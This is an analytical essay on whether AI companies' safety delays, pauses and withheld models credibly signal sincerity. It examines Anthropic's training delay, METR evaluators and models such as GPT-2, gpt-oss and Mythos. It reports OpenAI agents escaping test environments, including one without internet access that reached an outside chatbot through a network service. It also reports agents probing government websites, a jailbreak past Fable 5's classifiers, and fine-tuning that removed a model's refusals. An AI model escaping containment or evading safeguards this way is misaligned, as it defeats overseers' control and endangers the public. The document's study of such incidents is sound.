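Michael Spence described a solution in a 1973 paper on job markets. Employers can't see which applicants are able, but able people find schooling easier. If the required amount of schooling is worth the effort only for them, employers can identify them by their diplomas, even if they learned nothing useful. Schooling works as a signal because it is harder for less able people. If it were equally hard for everyone, employers couldn't judge ability from a diploma, however much effort it took to earn.

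The same holds for a company that delays a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delay costs any company $1 billion in sales and earns it goodwill worth $0.5 billion. A careful company values the extra safety at $0.8 billion and a careless one at $0.1 billion. The careful company comes out $0.3 billion ahead and the careless one $0.4 billion behind, so only the careful one delays. But if public praise raised the value of the goodwill to $1 billion, both would delay, and the public could no longer tell from a delay which company was careful.

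### Four kinds of cost

In October 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Decoding Intentions*, a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner that applies these ideas to AI. They wrote it mainly for policymakers, who risk entering a conflict by accident if they misread what other governments and companies intend. The report describes four ways a signal can be costly.

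A sender ties its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break. Amodei did this in September when he wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sunk costs are incurred at the start, like the money a company spends on a testing facility. Installment costs recur in the future, as when a company submits to continuing verification. Reducible costs are incurred up front, but the sender can recover them depending on what it does later. CSET's example is investing in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand.

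The centre defines costly signals as statements or actions whose sender loses something by backing down. This definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs poorly, since the money spent on a testing facility is gone whether or not the company uses it. By Spence's reasoning, a sunk cost is informative because an insincere company would have been less willing to spend the money.

Theorists of international relations already recognized two kinds of costly signal, tied hands and sunk costs. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added installment costs and reducible costs, and tested all four in experiments. Each made a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. One possible reason is that a sender can recover a reducible cost by behaving well, so an honest sender loses less than a dishonest one. Anthropic's spending on protecting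 its model weights may be a reducible cost, because the company recovers some of the money if the protection prevents a theft. However, a company that cared only about its trade secrets would make the same investment.

Signals can also affect other companies. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats good conduct in AI partly as a collective action problem, in which even well-meaning companies can't sustain better practices alone. A visible good practice may be worth encouraging because rivals copy it, even if it reveals little about the company that started it. This is also the logic of Amodei's Race to the Top.

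### The report and OpenAI's board

In one case study, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared OpenAI with Anthropic. They treated the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 as a costly signal of its concern for safety. But they thought OpenAI had drowned out this signal by releasing ChatGPT four months earlier, which set off a rush among its competitors.

Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar. The report credits Anthropic with restraint and with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have provoked, and it classes the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost. It also faults the company for explaining the delay in the middle of a long document on its website, where hardly anyone noticed it, so the signal could persuade few people.

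Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. The New York Times reported that Altman complained to her about the paper and told colleagues in an email that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended it as academic work, and OpenAI's leaders discussed whether to remove her. On 17 November 2023, she and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. He returned within five days, and she left the board. Toner later said that Altman had lied to other directors after the paper appeared to try to push her off the board. Altman has said he disagrees with her recollection. The paper was one of several grievances and does not by itself explain his dismissal.

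Still, the episode illustrates the theory. Anthropic's staff risk little by praising the company, but Toner had a lot to lose by doing so as a director of OpenAI, which gave readers more reason to believe her. Uncertainty about whom she was speaking for added to her risk. She had been at CSET since it was founded, according to ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, and wrote the report as a researcher there, but Altman treated it as a statement by a director of his company.

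### How much should a delay change anyone's mind?

A worked example with invented numbers shows how much more outsiders can learn from an act than from an essay. A sincere firm here means one that would give up money for safety, which is a stricter test than whether its leaders believe their own warnings. The example has 100 sincere firms and 100 insincere ones, so an observer who knows nothing else about a firm puts the chance that it is sincere at 50%.

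Suppose 90 of the sincere firms and 80 of the insincere ones would publish an essay calling for caution. An observer who reads one should raise the chance that the firm is sincere to 53%, because 90 of the 170 essays come from sincere firms. Now suppose 50 sincere firms and 10 insincere ones would undertake a costly delay. An observer who sees only the delay should put the chance at 83%, because 50 of those 60 firms are sincere.

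| What the firm does | Sincere firms that would | Insincere firms that would | Chance that the firm is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes an essay calling for caution | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Undertakes a costly delay | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Announces a delay that nobody can verify | 50% | 40% | 56% |

In the last row, outsiders can't check whether the delay is real, so insincere firms can gain goodwill by announcing a delay without delaying. If 40 of them do this, an observer learns little more from the announcement than from an essay. Sincere firms still give up just as much by delaying but get much less credit, so they have a selfish reason to want inspectors.

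With the same numbers, a firm's decision not to delay is only weak evidence that it is insincere. Half of the sincere firms and 90% of the insincere ones carry on, so the chance that a firm that carries on is sincere drops only from 50% to 36%. A sincere firm may carry on because it thinks a more careless rival would otherwise take the lead. Anthropic gives this reason for refusing to stop altogether.

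Anthropic's delay of November 2026, described earlier, belongs in the second row if it was costly and outsiders can verify it, and in the third if they can't. Amodei also asked readers to consider the company's record, writing that Anthropic had many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts part of this. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances in ways that aren't obvious. An act the company had no choice about isn't evidence of its sincerity, however much it cost.

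### What the delay bought

Lifland estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous AI by only days, because he assumes that Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Researchers keep finding better training methods and can use all of them when pretraining starts in January. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls such a stock of unused improvements a "software overhang" and warns that it could lead to a sudden burst of progress once training resumes, or that China could steal it before then.

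A waiting period slows AI research itself. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a post by elifland and romeo (2026), defines a lag as a rule that developers may use a model for AI research only if it has reached a set age or is no more capable than models of that age. Lifland estimated that the waiting period of 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The later milestone is delayed more because the delays compound. Researchers with weaker AI assistants take longer to build the next assistants, which then become available later to help build the ones after that.

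Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model separately to find the effect on superintelligence. They attribute the modest result to researchers carrying on with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the newest. They concluded that Amodei's proposals would not gain the "extra year or two" he had hoped for in September. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting research on making models more capable to 15% of a company's computing power would gain about a year. They think even a year is most likely not enough.

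| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone delayed | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| The same | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| The same length of wait | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
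| Legal wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| The same | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 days | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year | The "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

These figures depend on generous assumptions about the policies. Lifland assumed that the legal wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement in a model, but Amodei proposed it only for models with significantly greater capabilities. A company that could release many small improvements without waiting would lose less time. The estimates for the wait are medians of wide distributions, so the effects could easily be much larger or smaller.

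In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought that full automation of AI research would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed it. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If AI contributes less to research than they now believe, keeping the newest model from researchers for two weeks will make less difference.

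### What the delay cost Anthropic

A delay by one company can barely change when someone builds dangerous AI and still be expensive for that company, because its sales depend on how its best model compares with its rivals' that month. Lotz reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of its lead.

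That calculation probably overstates the loss, for the same reason that the delay does so little for safety. If Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the six weeks, the eventual model will be better than the one they would have trained in November, and the company will recover some of its lead. Amodei can't fully maintain both that the delay would set Anthropic back a long way and that it would barely slow the frontier, because the delay slows the frontier more if it sets Anthropic back further. If the forecasters are right, the setback is only a few days of progress, though the company would still lose sales while customers waited for the new model.

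RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought that OpenAI's own safety problems had forced it to slow down by about as much as Anthropic during the autumn. If so, this further reduced how much of its lead Anthropic gave up by slowing down.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published the essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A one-day rise can have many causes, especially in a company that had gone public only eleven days earlier. But if investors did reward the delay, insincere companies would have a reason to announce one too, as in the invented case where goodwill is worth $1 billion.

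### Could the delay be a sham?

Under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether anyone could tell if the delay was safety-washing, or presenting ordinary conduct as a safety measure. Companies spend months refining a model after pretraining it, and the same computers can do both jobs, so Anthropic might have had no pretraining to do in November and December anyway. Another commenter was suspicious because the six weeks would end around when the new Congress took office.

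Jacob Young replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that someone would blow the whistle if it were a cover for racing ahead. This is a good answer to one kind of sham, since many employees would know if Anthropic were secretly pretraining its next model in December. Jacob Coxon's resignation shows that at least one employee was willing to criticise the company in public despite the personal consequences. A commenter called Afterimage added that Amodei would lose trust for very little gain, and so would be tempted to fake a pause only within a few months of superintelligence. That is some reassurance now, but it means that the company's word would be least reliable just before superintelligence, when outsiders would most need to rely on it.

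The whistleblower argument is weaker against the sham Archimedes had in mind, because that sham requires no secret training run. Suppose pretraining was planned for November but would have slipped to January anyway. Anthropic could announce a delay and cite safety as the reason, and there would be no hidden activity in its data centres for anyone to photograph. Only the few people who set the schedule would know what would have happened otherwise, and they might not agree. In the invented example, if fear of exposure cut the share of insincere firms that announce a delay from 40% to 20%, the chance that a firm announcing a delay is sincere would rise from 56% to 71%. Anthropic's delay seems to be better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but weaker evidence than a delay that someone independent has confirmed.

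### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after its agents had escaped from a test. The first pause, in late July, lasted two weeks and followed the attack on Hugging Face. The second followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was working on a search task and was not supposed to have internet access found that it could reach a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. It used the service to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that OpenAI had announced improvements to the security of its tests in August, and concludes that they were insufficient.

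OpenAI disclosed the escape on 25 September and stopped training its most advanced models. Micah Carroll, who leads its preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that all inference (running trained models) for its most capable models would also remain stopped until the company had hardened its systems further. This went further than Anthropic's delay, which let staff keep using existing models for research. Each week of OpenAI's pause probably slowed its research more than a week of Anthropic's delay slowed Anthropic's.

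OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's delay. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company was reviewing incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Lawmakers were also pressing AI companies to slow down. A company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation would have paused too. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of sincere firms and 70% of insincere ones would pause after such an incident. Seeing a firm pause would then raise the probability that it is sincere from 50% to only 56%. Anthropic said that no incident prompted its delay. If that is true, an insincere company would have had less reason to do the same.

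OpenAI's pause had a clearer condition for ending than Anthropic's delay. According to Kahn, OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that it had closed the gap in its network controls and had tested the system by attacking it again. An outsider with access could check both. Anthropic's delay ends when the company is satisfied with its own alignment and security, which is much harder to check. OpenAI also told the press that it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged, according to Condon. This forecast doesn't commit OpenAI to another pause, but it should make one less embarrassing to announce.

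### Evaluators as a way to check

Embedded evaluators could settle some of these doubts by moving a company from the third row of the table to the second. Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Evaluators with this access could ask when pretraining had been due to start and see what the computers were doing instead.

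Six people can't watch everything, though, and companies can misdescribe their use of computing power more easily than one might expect. Lifland argues that nearly every promise about pace needs audited records of that use. Larsen and Dean give an illustrative record in which a company devotes 64% of its computing power to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. An auditor would have to confirm that the listed computers were doing what the company claimed and that none were missing from the list.

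The 14-day wait is harder to verify than the training delay. A pretraining run occupies many chips for weeks, but a researcher can consult a forbidden model in seconds. Lifland notes that auditors would need to separate internal work from customers' work, and check that a model sold to customers wasn't doing research that then came back to the company. They would also have to watch for staff using another company's newest model.

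Evaluators are useful to outsiders only if they can publish what they find. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. For METR's November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. Outsiders can't tell from this explanation whether a company sincerely wants to slow the race, because one that wanted to keep its trade secrets would say the same.

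METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. This protection is valuable because readers at least know where the gaps are. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR's headline finding, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, was also one that a newly listed company might welcome. A published finding that embarrassed the company would be better evidence that the arrangement works.

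METR's independence is therefore important. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. That covers METR's finances but not Karpf's worry that its staff will want jobs at Anthropic, which he has seen advertise entry-level posts at around $400,000 a year. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

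Gyges also objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. This is true, but if Anthropic removed the evaluators, METR could tell the public, and the company would have broken the clearest promise in Amodei's September essay. Those consequences constrain Anthropic, but they do less to prevent small retreats, such as leaving the evaluators out of a meeting or redacting slightly more than before. Amodei's proposed law would take the decision to end the access away from the company. Until legislators pass something like it, the evaluators can stay only as long as Anthropic would rather keep them than face the publicity of removing them.

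## Were models held back as too dangerous in fact dangerous?

Before there were embedded evaluators, the public mostly had to take a developer's word that a withheld model was dangerous. Enough evidence has since come out to check that claim in three cases.

| Model | Stated reason | What the developer withheld | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Malicious uses of machine-written text | The full model, while smaller versions came out in stages | Nearly nine months |
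| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | More safety tests before a release that nobody could reverse | The whole model | About three weeks past the planned date |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | Skill at breaking into software | The model, from all but about 50 organisations | Nine weeks, until a similar model went on general sale with safeguards |

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs after learning to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company was not releasing the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI released a much smaller version as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". From the start, then, it cited both the risk of misuse and a wish to try a new way of publishing.

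The first version had 124 million parameters, 8% of the full size. In May, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI switched from simply withholding the full model to what it called a "staged release" and published a version about a quarter of the full size. A half-size version followed in August and the full model in November. The pauses gave OpenAI and its research partners time to see how people used one version before releasing the next. In August OpenAI also said that malicious use of the half-size version could change its plan to release the full model.

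Some researchers dismissed all this as a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, questioned the fanfare in MIT Technology Review. Others thought OpenAI was right. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, argued that faking media had never been so easy, and that AI research could not go on for long unless researchers considered how people would misuse what they released. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, defended the release because he thought the field needed worked examples of how to publish risky research, which would be useful even if this model turned out to be harmless.

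*How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, summarises OpenAI's August 2019 report. OpenAI's partners had found that GPT-2's output could be as credible as New York Times articles, but OpenAI had found no malicious uses of the versions it had released. In November OpenAI still saw "no strong evidence of misuse", though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

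By August, OpenAI also knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. If withholding GPT-2 had been preventing a wave of fake news, some of it should have come through these copies. This test is imperfect, because some of the groups also staged their releases. But by November others had published larger models, so the staging protected hardly anyone. It served as practice instead, and OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2* (2019) that it had kept to its schedule to give the community "a test case".

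OpenAI was wrong, or at least early, about the danger of GPT-2, but right about where the technology was heading. It expected misuse to become more likely as machine-written text became more reliable and coherent, and better models did later fill the internet with slop. Clark's defence survives the lack of misuse, since practising caution can be useful even when the model turns out to be harmless. However, people who mistake the practice for a real warning are slower to respond to the next one. OpenAI also didn't stick with staged release. When it next published a language model for anyone to download, in 2025, it released both sizes on the same day.

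### The open-weight model of 2025

That model, gpt-oss, was open-weight, so users could download its weights, run it on their own computers and alter it. OpenAI postponed it twice. In June 2025 Altman delayed the launch because of a research result, unrelated to danger, that he called "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). On 11 July, a week before the new date, he postponed it again to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". Gizmodo (2025) quotes him as saying that once weights are out, "they can’t be pulled back". Aidan Clark, who worked on the model, also said that it "can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder (2025).

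ActuIA, a French AI magazine, soon suggested that delaying OpenAI's open model could also give the company time to position it against growing competition. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* described security as a good reason for a delay.

On 5 August, OpenAI released the model, its first open one since GPT-2 (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025), and published its tests alongside it. Most earlier tests of open models had measured how often a model refuses harmful requests, which is of little use if an attacker can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused,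 then trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, and on hacking exercises.

After the malicious training, gpt-oss was weaker overall than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already rated below its "High" level of danger. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. On most of the biology tests, another developer's open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss had before the malicious training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public. They probably overstated even this small increase, because they did not give the rival models the same training.

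These results don't show that Altman was wrong to delay. He had said only that OpenAI needed to check the model before doing something irreversible, not that it was dangerous, and a check can be reasonable even if it finds no danger. There is some evidence that OpenAI used the time for tests. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2, a Chinese open model released the same week as Altman's post, so they must have run at least that comparison during the delay. The delay may also have made the release easier to justify, because a model adds less to what is already available once a rival has released something similar.

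OpenAI assessed its own model, but the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the outside experts' recommendations that it rejected as well as those it adopted. Anyone can download the model, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the experiment.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that it said showed AI could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of serious flaws that the model had found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic limited access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important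 software, so that they could repair their products before attackers had similar tools.

A caption in Fortune, above Nolan (2026), *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, describes the model as one that Anthropic "initially deemed" too dangerous to release. Anthropic had said, more narrowly, that it did not plan to make this model generally available but hoped to offer others of the same class once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It was claiming that the model was dangerous without safeguards that did not yet exist, and a later release with safeguards would not contradict that claim.

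Reactions to Mythos were divided. The programmer Simon Willison found the security risks credible, and in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (Willison) he called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* (Marcus), quoted someone who suspected Mythos was overhyped because Anthropic was describing a powerful model that others could not evaluate. The podcast host Rob Wiblin made an alarmed video about the model, but in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* (Wiblin) he later put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at 50/50.

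Anthropic had partly prepared for the complaint that nobody could check its claims. For many flaws that were still unrepaired, it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint of a text that does not reveal the contents. When Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company knew of the flaw in April. This proves that the flaws were real, but not how much human help the model needed to find them or whether an older model could have found them too.

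### What outside testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had access to Mythos Preview. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thought would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

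Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews all the public evidence. It separates two skills that Anthropic had announced together, both of which an attacker needs. The first is finding a flaw, and the second is exploiting it, which means working out exactly how to use the flaw to crash a program or take it over.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were about equal, which Epoch AI attributes to the tests used. Some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, not the stronger version that Glasswing partners received. Other tests were so nearly solved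 that a better model could hardly score higher.

The evidence that Mythos Preview is unusually good at finding flaws is weaker than it first looks. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and organisations that suddenly search far more will find more flaws with any competent tool. In curl, a very widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already run other AI scanners over the code. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

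Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been good at this too. The model raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which saves people a lot of work, but its severity ratings still needed checking. Anthropic reported in its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that human reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical, and had confirmed that rating for 62% of them.

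So Anthropic was right that the model was unusually dangerous, mainly because of what it could do with a flaw once it had one. Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view in *Claude Mythos #3*, arguing that although Mythos was roughly what one should expect from a bigger model after a few more months, it had crossed a threshold at which these skills became "quite scary".

### From restriction to general sale in nine weeks

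On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarks on how quickly the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing the model publicly, in less than three months. Anthropic in fact changed its judgement within 18 days. On 22 May it had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and by the 9 June release it judged its own strong enough.

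However, the public did not get everything that Anthropic had withheld, and the hacking ability that caused the alarm stayed restricted for much longer than nine weeks. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, according to Anthropic's system card. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the blocks on hacking, only to Glasswing partners. In October, according to its page on Glasswing, the company replaced the project with a programme in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

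The release depended on those classifiers because the repairs were far from finished. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had repaired 75 of them. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic wrote at the launch that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours testing the classifiers for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks most of the blocked abilities at once, and had found none. It added that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

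Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. A US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers who got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite the safeguards.

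This time Anthropic argued that others were exaggerating the danger. It objected in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic) that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that several weaker public models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the jailbreak.

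Anthropic's claims in April and June concern different products. In April it called a model without safeguards dangerous, and in June it called one with safeguards safe. A cynic will still notice that Anthropic controlled the restriction in April and somebody else did in June. The June claim is easier to check, because anyone can give the same code to the weaker models. Officials were also worried about another company's model. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

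### Scoring a harm that did not happen

If no catastrophe follows a warning, the model may have been harmless, it may have been dangerous but delayed long enough for defenders to prepare, or attackers may not have tried to use it. The best way to tell these apart is to look for cases where people could use a similar model despite the delay. The five copies of GPT-2 suggest that it was harmless. For Mythos Preview, sceptics cite GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched without a disaster. That comparison is weak because GPT-5.5 was clearly worse at exploiting flaws and, as Axios notes, OpenAI gives unrestricted access only to vetted users.

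A better test will come when someone publishes an open-weight model as skilled as Mythos Preview, since users will be able to remove its refusals, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. A surge of successful attacks on software that nobody had checked would support the April warning, which would otherwise look exaggerated unless defenders had improved everywhere in the meantime.

Anthropic's list of unrepaired flaws offers another test. If criminals start using a flaw on the list before anyone has published a repair, they must have found it themselves, so the danger was real and an earlier repair would have prevented the attack. Anthropic could use the published fingerprints to prove that the flaw was already on its list. If years pass and attackers use none of these flaws before repairs are published, finding them early achieved little. Attacks that start after a repair is published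 are much weaker evidence, because attackers can study the repair to find the flaw.

Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. This is close to a direct test of how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, which would give both models the same code and the same budget. Opus 4.6 had presumably already found some of the easy flaws, which makes the result more impressive, but it would be less impressive if Mozilla had spent ten times as much on the search.

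None of these tests would show why Anthropic restricted the model, and Anthropic benefited from the restriction. Its web page *Defense at the pace threats now demand* cites Mozilla's results with Mythos Preview and praise from Firefox's technology chief to sell security products. Some of the world's richest companies became partners, and they were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. Holding back a model is a costly signal only if the lost sales are worth more than the prestige and business gained.

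The prices are mild evidence that Anthropic was not selling exclusivity. It charged $10 and $50 for both Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, whereas a company that wanted to profit from scarcity would have kept the restricted version expensive. A shortage of computing power is harder to rule out as a reason for withholding Mythos Preview. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it expected more demand than it could be sure of meeting, and planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks until it had enough capacity. If it was just as short of computing power in April, it could not have sold Mythos Preview widely anyway, and gave up little by withholding it.

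Anthropic's internal records from before the April announcement would help show how many customers it could have served, which organisations it turned away and why, and whether it had set a standard for the safeguards before knowing it could meet that standard. OpenAI published a rough condition of this kind for GPT-2 in August 2019. Anthropic has now paused general releases again until its misuse filters improve. An embedded evaluator could record now what counts as improvement, then check the filters against that definition when the pause ends.

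## What have past statements committed companies to, and were they kept?

Most of what AI companies promised in late 2026 is too recent to judge, but they have had years to keep or break their earlier promises. Five of the older ones have caused most of the argument. In each case, people disagree about whether the company broke its promise largely because they disagree about what it promised.

### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

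When Anthropic launched its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said the largest beat competitors' models on most common benchmarks. Some people who had followed the company were angry because they thought it had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

Anthropic came closest to such a promise in print in a 2023 post on its safety views, where it wrote that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It gave this as a reason for not publishing some of its research. Read strictly, the line expresses a wish, which Anthropic could hold and still act against for the sake of another.

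Stronger versions circulated by word of mouth. The investor Dustin Moskovitz reportedly came away from talking to Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier" with a launch. Someone else who discussed the subject with Amodei in October 2022 remembered a different policy, under which Anthropic would train frontier models for safety research but release only its second-best ones. Defenders of the company replied that its staff had only been sharing general thoughts about strategy. Without a record of the conversations, outsiders cannot settle who is right.

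Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concedes that Anthropic may never have strictly promised anything, but argues it should have known that many people believed it had and were basing major life decisions on that belief. He quotes Ruben Bloom, who helps run LessWrong, recalling that Anthropic employees gave him the assurance in 2022 as a reason to worry less about their work.

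Even on this looser reading, Claude 3 was a doubtful breach. Its defenders pointed out that on most tests it was little better than the year-old GPT-4. The later models are clearer cases, and by October 2026 Amodei was openly defending Anthropic's position in the lead. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Amodei wrote that the Race to the Top works far better "if the company practicing them is at the frontier". Anthropic broke no written promise here, but it benefited from a belief it could have corrected with one blog post.

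### The pause that Anthropic promised and withdrew

Anthropic put its promise to pause in writing in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they might be and set precautions for each level. Anthropic committed, in bold type on the second page, to "pause the scaling" or hold back new models from release if its ability to build them outstripped its ability to take the precautions. PC Gamer quotes a softer wording, in which the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

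Anthropic also kept the right to revise the policy, so on a strict reading it had promised to follow whichever version was in force. The policy was a promise to stop only if read loosely.

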